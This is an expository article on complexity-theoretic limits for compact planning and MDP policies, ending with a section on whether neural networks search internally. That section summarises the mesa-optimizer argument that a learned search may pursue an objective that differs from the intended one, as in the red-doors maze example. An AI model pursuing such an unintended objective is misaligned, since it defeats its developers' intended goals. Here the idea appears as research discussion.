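The theorem allows a policy to return any permitted output in states from which no plan exists. Jonsson and colleagues also considered stricter policies that immediately return "give up" in any such state. With a policy of this kind, a robot whose goal is unreachable could switch to another goal before taking useless actions that might make that one unreachable too.

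Running such a policy once on the initial state reveals whether a plan exists. In Hex, for example, deciding whether the player to move can force a win is PSPACE-complete. A Turing machine can solve this problem with polynomial memory, and Bylander's method converts that machine into a planning problem. Each board size has one set of actions, and the initial state contains the position. A compact, fast policy that recognises hopeless states would decide any position in a single run, so P/poly would contain all of PSPACE.

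Karp and Lipton also showed that if PSPACE problems had small circuits, all of PSPACE would shrink to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a greater collapse than the one in the central theorem. In Hex, for example, one such circuit could label every position on a board as a win or a loss for the player to move. The labels are correct if they are right for all finished games and if every other position is labelled a win exactly when some move leads to a position labelled a loss for the opponent. Checking one position is quick, because there are no more moves than cells on the board. Deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position is therefore a second-level problem, because the answer is yes exactly when there is a small circuit that labels the position a win and whose labels pass this check for all positions.

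PSPACE contains NP, so assuming that PSPACE lies outside P/poly is safer than assuming the same of NP. Even if NP had polynomial-size circuits, compact policies that recognise hopeless states would still be impossible in general, provided that PSPACE did not have such circuits too.

Bäckström and Jonsson extended the argument from policies to planners that receive a hint. The hint can be any information of polynomial length about a problem's facts and actions, even if no computer could find it, but it cannot depend on the initial state or the goal. If such hints always let a polynomial-time algorithm decide whether a plan exists, the hierarchy would collapse. Bäckström and Jonsson applied this result to several methods that speed up planners with stored knowledge, including abstraction hierarchies, libraries of earlier plans and macros (sequences of actions that a planner treats as one action).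 These methods can help a great deal in particular domains, but none can work in general. The result does not directly cover landmarks, which are intermediate goals that every plan must achieve, because a planner adds them separately for each instance.

### Hard problems with trivial policies

PSPACE-completeness alone does not rule out compact policies for planning, as Bylander's conversion of Turing machines into planning problems shows. A deterministic machine has at most one possible next step, so each valid state of the planning problem allows at most one action, and the policy only has to find and return it. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for these problems, but Bäckström and Jonsson note that finding the next action takes polynomial time.

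The policy reveals whether the machine accepts its input only when the policy is run to the end, which can take exponentially many steps. On the 3-SAT problems, a run takes only polynomially many steps, so running a good policy would solve a hard problem quickly. In the construction with the two opening actions, the plan can be exponentially long, but the first action already reveals the answer. A proof against compact policies needs a hard question that is answered early in the run.

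PSPACE-completeness does not measure running time either. In *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson quote Richard Stearns's 1994 Turing Award lecture, in which he saw no reason to believe that PSPACE-complete problems take more time than NP-complete ones. Most of the lower bounds on planning time in their article assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and although those bounds may still be true, they are no longer justified.

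The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is a familiar case of a long plan with a simple policy. There are three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The goal is to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or about 1.8 × 10^19 for 64 discs. The following rule chooses the next move from any legal arrangement:

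1. Start with the largest disc, and take the goal peg as its target.
2. If the disc is on its target, give the next smaller disc the same target.
3. If it is not, write down the move of this disc to its target. Give the next smaller disc the third peg as its target, so that it will be out of the way.
4. After reaching the smallest disc, make the last move written down.

The policy checks each disc once, so it chooses each move in 64 short steps, even though the full plan would take more than half a million years at a million moves per second.

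The plan also has a compact description, made of macros that contain other macros. To move ten discs, for example, one moves nine to the spare peg, moves the tenth, and then moves the nine on top of it. Bäckström and Jonsson show that when a plan has such a description, one can look up the action at any position in polynomial time, without going through the earlier ones.

Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some plans with simple policies have no compact representation that allows fast lookup at any position. Bäckström and Jonsson constructed an instance whose only plan goes through every 3-SAT formula over n variables. For each formula, the plan tries all 2^n assignments and then takes an action that records whether the formula is satisfiable. The policy is trivial because at most one action is possible at any time. If there are m possible clauses, each formula takes 2^n(m + 3) +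 3 actions, so the position of any formula's record is easy to calculate. A compact representation that allowed fast lookup at that position would therefore solve 3-SAT and collapse the hierarchy.

Bäckström and Jonsson could not settle whether every solvable instance has a plan that a small program can print one action at a time, taking only polynomial time between actions. Such a program has to do less than a policy, because it starts from one known initial state and can have information about that state built in.

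### Random walks in reversible domains

Jonsson and colleagues found a policy that is compact, fast and almost certain to succeed in any reversible domain, where after any action another action can restore the previous state. The blocks world and the Towers of Hanoi are reversible in suitable encodings. Planning in reversible domains is still hard in general, since deciding whether a plan exists remains PSPACE-complete.

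The policy moves at random to a state one action away. In a reversible domain the walk can never get stuck, because it can always retrace its steps. From a state with d neighbours, it takes the next step along a given path to the goal with probability 1/d. If it goes elsewhere, it returns after 2E/d steps on average, where E is the number of connections between states. It needs about d attempts, so advancing one step along the path takes about 2E steps. With n facts there can be 2^n states, and both the path and E can be exponentially large. The policy also counts its steps, and stops once the chance of missing a reachable goal is below a chosen limit, such as 1%. The counter needs only a few bits for each fact, so the policy remains compact.

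The random walk's drawback is the number of steps it takes. Jonsson and colleagues describe a reversible counter with n facts in which the shortest plan passes through all 2^n states in a line. For ten facts, the plan has 1,023 steps, while the random walk takes 1,023^2 steps on average, or more than a million. Any policy would need exponentially many steps here, but the random walk takes the square of the minimum on average.

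They also built a randomised planner, Stocplan, and compared it with Graphplan, a deterministic planner, on several domains. Neither was consistently faster, and no single characteristic of a domain reliably predicted how well Stocplan would do.

A limit on the time per action barely constrains a policy that can waste actions. Bäckström and Jonsson illustrate this with a program for reversible domains that runs an ordinary planner in the background. While the planner is working, the program meets the time limit by repeatedly taking an action and undoing it. When the planner finds the next useful action, the program takes it, then resumes taking and undoing actions.

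Neither this trick nor a random walk works on the 3-SAT problems, because none of their actions can be undone. If a formula with 100 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment, a policy that chooses the values at random has one chance in 2^100 of reaching the goal.

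## Proofs for random environments and near-optimal policies

A policy for the 3-SAT planning problems must reach the goal from every state that has a plan, and actions in these problems always have the same effects. In practice, a robot that completes 90% of its tasks may be good enough, and its actions may have random effects. In 2002, two independent papers extended the limit to random environments, and one of them also covers policies that earn only a small fraction of the best possible reward.

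### Markov decision processes

The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a probability for each possible result of taking an action in a state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy again maps states to actions, but it is now judged by its value, the expected total reward from a given state, rather than by whether it reaches a goal. A reward received after t steps is often multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that the total stays finite. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state.

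Writing out every transition probability quickly becomes impractical. Liberatore's *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2004) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. There are 1,024 states, so a table with a probability for each action and each pair of states has more than ten million entries. The factored form instead has a small table for each coin. A coin's next side depends only on its present side and the action, so there are 20 cases per coin and 200 for all ten.

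The state of a factored process consists of n bits, and a table for each bit gives the probability that it will be 1 at the next step. This probability may depend on the action and a few of the current bits. The tables are short even though there are 2^n states. The question is whether a process with such a short description always has a compact policy that is optimal, or at least good.

### Arthur–Merlin games

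*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) uses Arthur–Merlin games to construct processes that have no good compact policies. Arthur is a computer that runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that a statement is true. In each round, Arthur tosses coins and tells Merlin the results, and Merlin answers. At the end, Arthur accepts or rejects the statement. If it is true, Merlin must have a way of answering that always leads Arthur to accept. If it is false, Arthur must reject it with overwhelming probability, whatever Merlin answers.

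For an NP problem, Arthur needs no coins, because Merlin can simply send a solution for him to check. The coins allow Arthur to check statements that have no known short proof, such as the number of assignments that satisfy a formula. Suppose Merlin claims that exactly three of the four assignments to x and y satisfy "x or y". The polynomial p(x, y) = x + y − xy is 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so the claim is that its four values add up to 3. Arthur and Merlin calculate modulo a prime number, such as 101, and proceed as follows:

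1. Merlin sends the polynomial g(x) = p(x, 0) + p(x, 1), which simplifies to x + 1. Arthur checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
2. Arthur picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Merlin must now show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) equals g(5), which is 6.
3. Merlin sends h(y) = p(5, y), which simplifies to 5 − 4y. Arthur checks that h(0) + h(1) = 6.
4. Arthur picks another random number, say 10, and checks that h(10) = p(5, 10). Both are −35, so he accepts.

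If Merlin falsely claims that there are four satisfying assignments, he has to send some g with g(0) + g(1) = 4, so g cannot be x + 1. Arthur allows only polynomials of degree one here, and two different ones agree at no more than one point. Merlin's polynomial therefore almost always has the wrong value at Arthur's random number, and he must defend another false claim in the next round. Arthur can check the last claim himself. He accepts the original false claim with probability at most 2/101 (about 2%), and he can make this probability as small as he likes by using a larger prime.

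The method needs one round per variable, so it works even for a formula with 100 variables, where Arthur could never check all 2^100 assignments. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this technique around 1990, and Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE. Merlin can therefore convince Arthur that a player can force a win from some position in Hex, although writing out the winning strategy might take exponential space. Games with a fixed number of rounds seem much weaker. The problems they can handle form the class AM, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is smaller than PSPACE.

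### Merlin's strategy as a policy

Allender and colleagues turned the game into a decision process in which Arthur is the environment and Merlin is the agent. A state is a complete snapshot of Arthur's computation, including everything in his memory. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and three kinds of step:

- When Merlin is to speak, the action is the next bit of his message.
- When Arthur tosses a coin, it comes up heads with probability 1/2, whatever the action.
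- When Arthur calculates, the snapshot moves on by one step of his program, whatever the action.

A Turing machine reads and writes only at its current position, so each bit of the next snapshot depends on a constant number of bits in the present one. The process therefore has a short factored description. Only accepting states carry a reward, so the total reward is 1 for an accepted game and 0 for a rejected one.

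The statement Merlin wants to prove is part of the initial state, as the formula was in the 3-SAT planning problems, so a single process covers all n-bit statements. The value of the optimal policy is the probability that Arthur accepts when Merlin plays perfectly, which is 1 for a true statement and nearly 0 for a false one.

Allender and colleagues proved that if PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, there is a family of factored processes, one for each n, such that for any polynomials p and q there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size p(n) computes a policy that earns more than 1/q(n) of the optimal reward. Compact policies for these processes therefore cannot guarantee even 1/n^10 of the optimum.

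The proof turns a policy into a decision procedure by sampling. Suppose that a small circuit always earns at least 1% of the optimum. To test a statement, the procedure plays the game 10,000 times, with the circuit as Merlin and random coin tosses for Arthur, and answers "true" if Arthur accepts at least once. If the statement is true, Arthur accepts each game with probability at least 1%, so the chance that he rejects all 10,000 is at most about 2 × 10^−44. Suppose also that the rules of the game limit the probability of acceptance to 2^−100 per game when the statement is false. Then the chance that Arthur accepts any of the 10,000 games is less than 10^−26.

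Adleman's method then removes the need for coin tosses. There are about 10^15 statements of 50 bits, and the chance that a random list of tosses gives a wrong answer for at least one of them is below 10^−10, so some list gives the right answer for all of them. Building that list into the procedure turns it into an ordinary circuit of polynomial size that decides a PSPACE problem, which contradicts the assumption.

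The proof works because policies get almost no reward when the statement is false. For these processes, a policy that wins one game in a hundred is therefore as informative as a perfect one. Allender and colleagues add that the problem can be chosen so that every compact policy does very badly on a non-negligible fraction of states.

For deterministic environments, the proof for policies that only had to reach the goal relied on the assumption about NP, because a short successful run proves that a plan exists. With Arthur's random questions, successful runs can provide evidence for any statement in PSPACE. The theorem for random environments can therefore use the safer assumption about PSPACE, even though it requires less of the policy.

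A second theorem rules out compact policies that come within an exponential factor of the optimum, on the stronger assumption that AM does not contain PSPACE. Sampling does not work here, because a policy that earns 2^−100 of the optimum would almost never win a game. Instead, Merlin sends Arthur the policy's circuit and proves that the policy wins often enough, using Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser's method for showing that a set is large.

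Suppose a game involves 1,000 coin tosses. If the statement is true, the circuit wins for at least 2^900 of the 2^1000 possible sequences, and if it is false, no strategy wins for more than 2^800. Arthur picks a random function that maps each sequence to 850 bits and a random 850-bit target, then asks Merlin for a winning sequence that the function maps to the target. With 2^900 winning sequences, about 2^50 map to the target, and Merlin can almost certainly name one. With 2^800, the chance that any does is at most 2^−50. This exchange takes a fixed number of messages, so if such circuits existed, AM would contain PSPACE.

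### Solutions that are hard to find and solutions that do not exist

Researchers already knew that computing an optimal policy from the description of a factored process is hard. Allender and colleagues stress that this left open whether each process has a compact optimal policy that is merely hard to find. They compare it with 3-colouring, the problem of giving each point in a network one of three colours so that no two linked points match. Every 3-colourable network has a short solution, though finding it may take a very long time. For 1,000 points, the solution fits in 2,000 bits. By contrast, the processes built from Arthur–Merlin games have no good compact policy, so no search for one can succeed, however long it runs.

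The distinction matters for learning, where most of the effort goes into finding a policy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) presented an algorithm that learns the probabilities in a factored process and acts near-optimally. Its running time is polynomial in the number of table entries, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states. But the algorithm relies on a separate procedure for approximate planning, and no such procedure can produce a good compact policy for the game processes, even with complete knowledge of the environment.

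### Compact optimal policies

The other paper of 2002 concerns policies that must be exactly optimal. Liberatore (2002), in *The Size of MDP Factored Policies*, used a process that generates a random 3-SAT formula and asks the agent to bet on whether it is satisfiable. In the version that Liberatore published in 2004, the process for n variables goes through these stages:

1. The agent repeats one action, which each time adds a random literal to a list. The finished list makes up a formula of 8n^3 clauses.
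2. The agent chooses S, for "satisfiable", or U, for "unsatisfiable".
3. The agent takes one further action for each variable, which gives it a random value.

After U, the reward is always 2. After S, it is 2^(n+1) if the random values satisfy the formula and 1 if they do not. With three variables and one satisfying assignment, S earns 16 with probability 1/8 and 1 otherwise, an average of 2.875. If no assignment satisfies the formula, S always earns 1. The optimal policy therefore chooses S exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

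Every formula with n variables can arise in the same process, so a compact optimal policy for each n would put NP in P/poly and collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Remembering past states does not help a policy, since the current state already contains the whole list. The result also applies to any other polynomial-size data from which a program could find the next action in polynomial time.

Liberatore states in the 2002 abstract that optimal policies can require exponential space, but the proof only rules out polynomial size. For these processes, a circuit version of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm would be an optimal policy of subexponential size. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, so the circuit could compute the exact expected reward of choosing S.

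The limit for this process disappears if the policy may be slightly suboptimal. A policy that always chooses S earns at least half of the optimum for every formula, because it does worse than the optimum only when the formula is unsatisfiable, getting 1 instead of 2. Always choosing U does better on average, because satisfiable formulas are very rare. With three variables, the formula has 216 random clauses, and a given assignment satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)^216, or about 3 × 10^−13. Always choosing U therefore reduces the expected reward by less than one part in 100 billion. Liberatore acknowledged that Allender and colleagues had improved on the result by covering approximately optimal policies and by using a weaker assumption.

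### Finding the best policy of a given size

If the optimal policy is too large to store, one can look for the best policy that fits. Liberatore studied how hard it is to decide whether a policy of a given size and reward exists, for processes that run for a polynomial number of steps. The answer involves the class PP, whose typical problem is deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. NP^PP is the class of problems where one can guess a solution and check it using immediate answers to PP questions.

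| Question | Complexity |
| --- | --- |
| Does this policy earn more than k? | PP-complete |
| Does any policy of size at most z earn at least k? | NP^PP-complete |
| Does any policy of any size earn at least k? | PSPACE-hard |

In the second question, z is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. NP^PP contains the polynomial hierarchy, so Liberatore concluded that limiting the size of the policy does not make the problem much easier. The table also leads to another proof that compact optimal policies do not always exist. If they did, answering the second question with a large enough z would also answer the third, and NP^PP would contain PSPACE, which theorists consider unlikely.

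Many algorithms search for a value function, which gives the expected reward from each state, rather than directly for a policy. When each action has only a few possible results, deciding whether a suitable value function of limited size exists is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This is easier than the corresponding problem for policies. However, Liberatore showed that, unless the complexity classes of the two problems are equal, some compact policies have value functions with no compact representation.

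*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a process where the policy is much simpler than the value function. The state contains a Boolean circuit, its input and the gate outputs computed so far. Each action evaluates one gate, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the circuit's final output is 1. An optimal policy evaluates the lowest-numbered gate whose inputs are ready, but predicting the reward requires knowing the output of the whole circuit.

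Some limits on computing value functions with very shallow circuits can be proved without unproved assumptions. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024) describe processes whose probabilities and rewards can be computed by constant-depth circuits of polynomial size, but whose function for the value of each action in each state requires exponential size at constant depth. Deeper circuits may still compute this function easily, and a large value function does not imply a large policy.

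Proving that no compact policy exists, when policies may be circuits of any depth, currently requires some unproven assumption. Liberatore proved that if P = PSPACE, every process that runs for a polynomial number of steps has a compact optimal policy, at least if the policy may use its history. An unconditional proof that some of these processes have no compact optimal policy would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE differ. Liberatore's argument also works under the weaker assumption that PSPACE problems have polynomial-size circuits. Together with the theorem by Allender and colleagues, this means that compact optimal policies exist for all these processes exactly when P/poly contains PSPACE.

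Nobody had ruled this out when OpenAI released its mathematical results in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, pointed out that the release did not include a proof that NEXP lies outside P/poly. NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time, contains PSPACE, so proving that PSPACE lies outside P/poly would be at least as hard.

### Tasks that allow good approximations

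The theorem about near-optimal policies covers a family of processes that Allender and colleagues constructed to prove it. Their environment runs the checking procedure of an interactive proof, and the agent receives no reward until the end, when it gets either the full reward or none. Many tasks are easier to solve approximately. In the blocks world, the rule for settled blocks takes at most twice the minimum number of moves, because it moves each unsettled block at most twice and any plan must move each of them at least once.

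Even the 3-SAT planning problems become much easier if a policy gets credit for partial success. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the formula's clauses that the policy marks, and each clause has three different variables. Setting the variables at random satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A compact policy can guarantee at least this fraction by taking the variables in order and giving each one the value that would satisfy more clauses on average if the remaining variables were set at random.

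There is still a limit at a higher level of performance. In 1997, Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of clauses above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for satisfiable formulas. A compact, fast policy that marked at least 90% of the clauses in every satisfiable formula would therefore put NP in P/poly.

Max Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, has a similar threshold. It becomes a planning problem when an agent assigns one point at a time and its reward is the number of links between the groups. A compact policy can run a standard approximation algorithm, based on semidefinite programming, and get at least 87.8% of the maximum. OpenAI's release in October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. Aaronson reports that the release also included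 a direct proof for Max Cut. If NP is not contained in P/poly, no compact, fast policy can guarantee 88% on every network.

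## Whether search inside a network escapes the limit

The theorems showing that small reactive policies cannot solve some planning problems apply equally to small, fast networks that search internally. Search has an advantage only if its running time can grow with the problem. The theorems therefore do not show that a small network could solve these problems by searching, and they do not support the alignment researchers who expect training to produce such networks.

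### The argument from varied tasks

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the argument for internal search in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a learned algorithm a "mesa-optimizer" if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective. That objective may differ from the intended one, because training selects a network only for its results. For example, if all the doors in the training mazes are red, a network trained to reach doors may instead look for routes to red things.

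The argument compares two places where the work of finding good actions can happen. Training can build tuned responses into the network, or the network can work out a response when it meets a task. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Their model has an environment with N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest evenly over the instances. Each instance then receives this many bits:

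(P − f(x))/N + x

The first term shrinks as N grows. The second does not, because the network can direct its whole search at whichever instance it faces.

Suppose P is 1,000,000 and each bit of search requires 1,000 bits of training. Search alone then provides 1,000 bits for each instance, however many instances there are. Stored responses alone provide 10,000 bits for each instance when there are 100 instances, but only 100 bits each when there are 10,000. At this rate, search is better whenever there are more than 1,000 instances.

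A second part of the argument is that training methods tend to favour simple networks, and a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour. A list of the turns through one long maze may be longer than a general method for solving mazes. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze solver even if the training environment contained only one maze. Hubinger made both points briefly in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that search "generalizes really well" and is a relatively simple procedure.

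Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model, and they list several factors that work against search. Tic-tac-toe does not need search because simple rules are enough for perfect play. The network's computing power also limits how large x can be. A penalty on running time would favour responses prepared during training, although memory that persists between steps would favour search by giving it more time. They also conjecture, speculatively, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem is ever a mesa-optimizer.

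This argument is about which of many possible networks training is likely to find, so it does not use the complexity theorems, which are about whether any suitable network exists.

### Search on a fixed budget

A network usually makes a decision in one forward pass, which sends the input through every layer once. The architecture fixes the amount of arithmetic in a pass, and any search the network does during the pass is part of that arithmetic. A compact network that solved the 3-SAT planning problems this way would still be a compact, fast policy. Jonsson and colleagues stress that their theorem rules out any such mechanism "whatsoever".

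A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10^30 assignments. A network that could test a billion of them in one pass would cover fewer than one in 10^21. A cleverer search might rule out many assignments at once, but the theorem excludes a search that always succeeds in polynomial time.

The theorem puts the same limit on two networks of similar size, even if one searches and the other relies on stored responses, so it does not help compare them. The network that searches may still solve many more instances, depending on the task.

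In August 2022, Ivan Vendrov argued in *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, that a fixed budget also weakens the compression argument. Without a limit on running time, the shortest program that works is usually some form of search. An extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. The goal of training a network, by contrast, is the best approximate solution within a fixed budget. Vendrov's example is 50 serial steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation used for search is unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as random mazes, where heuristics may have no shortcut to exploit.

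A further disadvantage of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, is that each layer has its own weights and can pass information only to later layers (NicholasKees and janus, 2022, *Searching for Search*). A search that evaluates possible positions at five successive stages therefore needs five copies of the evaluation procedure, and the network has to learn each copy separately. This duplication removes some of the brevity that was supposed to make search attractive.

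In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth replied to Vendrov that efficient search need not go through plans one by one. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might start with the tightest constraint, a free slot in the calendar, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be at that time. This rules out most possible trips without considering them. In a comment, Vendrov agreed that general methods for producing such shortcuts were a strong reason to expect internal search. He still rejected the compression argument, arguing that training favours small weights, which need not give a short description.

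Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov used it for a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best one. Wentworth used "general-purpose search" for a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. Oliver Sourbut objected in another comment that Wentworth's definition seems to include inverting a matrix to find the line that best fits some data, which does not compare alternatives.

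The same distinction arises in planning. Suppose that each clause in a 3-SAT planning problem requires an odd number of its three literals to be true, instead of at least one. The clauses then form a system of linear equations, which Gaussian elimination can solve for 100 variables in roughly a million steps. A compact policy could run Gaussian elimination before giving each variable a value. It would do a fair amount of run-time computation without comparing possible actions. A policy that tried assignments in turn might need 2^100 trials. The complexity theorems depend only on size and running time, so they apply under any definition of search.

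### Two ways around the theorem

The theorem holds only if the policy's size and running time are both limited. Jonsson and colleagues proved that without either one of these limits, every planning problem has a policy that always reaches the goal if it is reachable and immediately gives up otherwise.

A policy of unlimited size can store the first action of a shortest plan for every state that has a plan. It can arrange these actions in a decision tree that tests one fact at a time. With n facts, n tests are enough to find the right action, but the tree can have 2^n endpoints. The 3-SAT planning problem for three variables has 222 facts. A computer could run 222 tests almost instantly, but the full tree would have about 7 × 10^66 endpoints, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

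If time is unlimited, the policy can be a planner that finds a shortest plan and returns only its first action. The planner receives the list of actions and the goal as extra inputs, so the same program works for every problem and its size does not grow. To save memory, Jonsson and colleagues use Walter Savitch's 1970 midpoint method, described earlier for Bylander's result. The planner uses it to find the length of the shortest plan from the current state, then looks for an action that leads to a state one step closer to the goal.

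The method repeats the same work many times. With n facts, checking for a single plan can take about 2^(n^2 + n) basic steps. For ten facts, that is about 10^33 steps, although there are only 1,024 states. A planner that kept a list of visited states would be much faster, but the list could grow exponentially.

The claim that run-time computation must grow rests on the same kind of assumption as the theorem. If P equalled PSPACE, a planner could find the first action of a shortest plan in polynomial time, and neither way around the theorem would be needed.

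The tree and the planner correspond to the two places where Hubinger and colleagues say the search can happen. The tree stores the results of a search already done for every state, while the planner searches when it has to act. No training process could fill in 10^66 endpoints one by one, so for large problems only the planner is a realistic model for a network. But the planner succeeds because it can keep searching for as long as an instance requires. A network limited to one forward pass does the same amount of arithmetic for an easy formula as for a hard one of the same length.

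### Simple rules and complex policies

A better argument for search is that the rules of an environment can be far simpler than a good policy. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and in principle a player can work out the best move in any position from them, although no one could write down all of those moves. A network might likewise store the rules and use them to choose actions. Two papers make this comparison between rules and policies precise for Markov decision processes.

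Both papers measure complexity by the depth of a circuit, which is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. The class AC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size and constant depth whose AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that such circuits cannot tell whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even.

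Zhu and colleagues used this fact to construct a process with simple rules. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all the bits are 0. A few layers of gates can compute the result of an action. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward exactly when that number is even. A circuit that computed the highest possible reward from each state would therefore also determine whether the number of 1s is even, which no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can do.

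Their more general construction has a pointer that visits each bit in a row. At each step, the agent either flips the bit at the pointer or moves the pointer on. Once the pointer has reached the last position and the bits match a target pattern, the agent earns 1 for every remaining step. With seven bits and 15 steps, an agent that starts with k wrong bits needs seven moves and k flips, which leaves 8 − k rewarded steps. The total reward is at least 5 exactly when most of the bits were initially right. AC0 circuits also cannot decide whether most bits are 1. In another version, flips only work when the bits satisfy some condition, and the result holds for nearly all conditions drawn at random from a simple class.

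These unconditional results concern only the value of each state, and the best policies are as simple as the rules of the processes. In the first process, the agent can flip any two 1s. In the second, it corrects each wrong bit when the pointer reaches it. A network would gain nothing from search in either case.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Guhao Feng and Han Zhong, describes processes in which the policy is hard too. In their 3-SAT process, the state contains a formula with n clauses, an assignment of values to the variables and a step counter. It goes as follows:

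1. The agent chooses whether to give up or go on. If it gives up, it eventually receives 0.5.
2. If it goes on, it sets n variables, one at a time.
3. It receives 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and nothing otherwise.

The best first action is to go on if the formula is satisfiable and give up otherwise, so computing it is NP-complete. As in Liberatore's betting process, the agent faces the hard question early. But the rules are in AC0, because each action changes at most one bit of the assignment and the counter, and a shallow circuit can check the assignment against all the clauses at once.

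The construction extends to every NP problem. The state then describes a nondeterministic Turing machine, which has two possible next steps at each point, and the agent chooses between them. The machine's rules are simple, but choosing well can be as hard as any problem in NP.

Feng and Zhong also restated these results in terms of neural networks. They used the class TC0, which adds majority gates to AC0 circuits. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. A network with a constant number of layers and polynomial width can represent the rules of the 3-SAT process. If TC0 does not contain NP, no such network can represent the best policy. Under the stronger assumption that P/poly does not contain NP, no network of polynomial size can represent the best policy, however many layers it has.

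Feng and Zhong note that small networks of constant depth can compute majorities, so these networks can represent everything in the processes of Zhu and colleagues, including the values. The 3-SAT process therefore gives much better evidence than those processes do that rules can be simpler than policies.

A compact network may still be unable to compute the policy from the rules. A network that knew the rules of the 3-SAT process could simulate different assignments, but for 100 variables it might have to simulate 2^100 of them before taking its first action. Feng and Zhong deliberately leave this computation out of their comparison and treat errors from planning with a learned model as a separate subject. Their result supports storing the rules only if the network also has enough time to use them.

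The rules can be more complex than an optimal policy, as in a process with complicated dynamics and no rewards, where every policy is optimal. Feng and Zhong mention such processes but regard them as untypical. Both papers report experiments with simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo. Feng and Zhong trained an agent in each of four environments, recorded its behaviour, and then fitted networks of various sizes to the rules, the agent's actions and its estimates of future reward. In every environment, the networks fitted the rules most accurately and the estimates least accurately. Zhu and colleagues had compared only the rules and the estimates, in five environments, with a similar result.

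These experiments do not show that the robots needed to search. The policies in Feng and Zhong's experiment came from TD3, a training algorithm that produces an ordinary neural network mapping the state to an action. A compact reactive policy of the quality they measured therefore existed for each environment.

### Depth limits on transformers

Transformers have tighter limits than polynomial size and time. A transformer processes its whole input at once in a fixed number of layers, so its computation is wide but shallow. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can compute a single forward pass. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), this holds when the number of layers is fixed and each number inside the network has on the order of log n bits for an input of length n. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical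 network uses.

Transformers have been proved to lie within TC0, but which tasks this rules out depends on conjectures about what lies outside TC0. Many theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth proportional to log n. On this assumption, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve the following task in one pass for inputs of every length. Given the arrows of two separate chains and the name of one point, the transformer must find the last point on that point's chain.

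A person would follow the arrows, and because only one arrow leaves each point, the task involves no search. It is hard for a shallow network because it seems to need many steps in sequence. The proof begins with another task of this kind, which is complete for NC1, that of computing the combined effect of a long list of shuffles of five objects.

A similar limit affects planning even when the problem is small enough to write out in full. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues, again from standard assumptions, that transformers of fixed depth cannot determine in one pass whether two points in a graph are connected. If the input lists every state of a planning problem and every action between states, a plan exists when a path connects the starting state to a goal state. Ordinary algorithms can check this in time roughly proportional to the length of the list.

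Some limits on transformers can be proved without conjectures, though the known ones are narrower. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that transformers with hard attention, where each part of a layer reads from only one position in the input, cannot tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even. TC0 circuits can solve this problem by counting, so the proof does not extend to all transformers. The paper also mentions unconditional limits on transformers with several layers.

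All these results concern inputs that get longer while the number of layers stays fixed, so they may matter little for a particular large network. To follow a chain quickly, a network can first find the point two steps ahead of each point, then use those points to find the ones four steps ahead, and so on. Ten rounds cover more than 1,000 steps, and 20 cover more than a million. A network with several dozen layers has room for this many rounds, though training might not find the method. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit.

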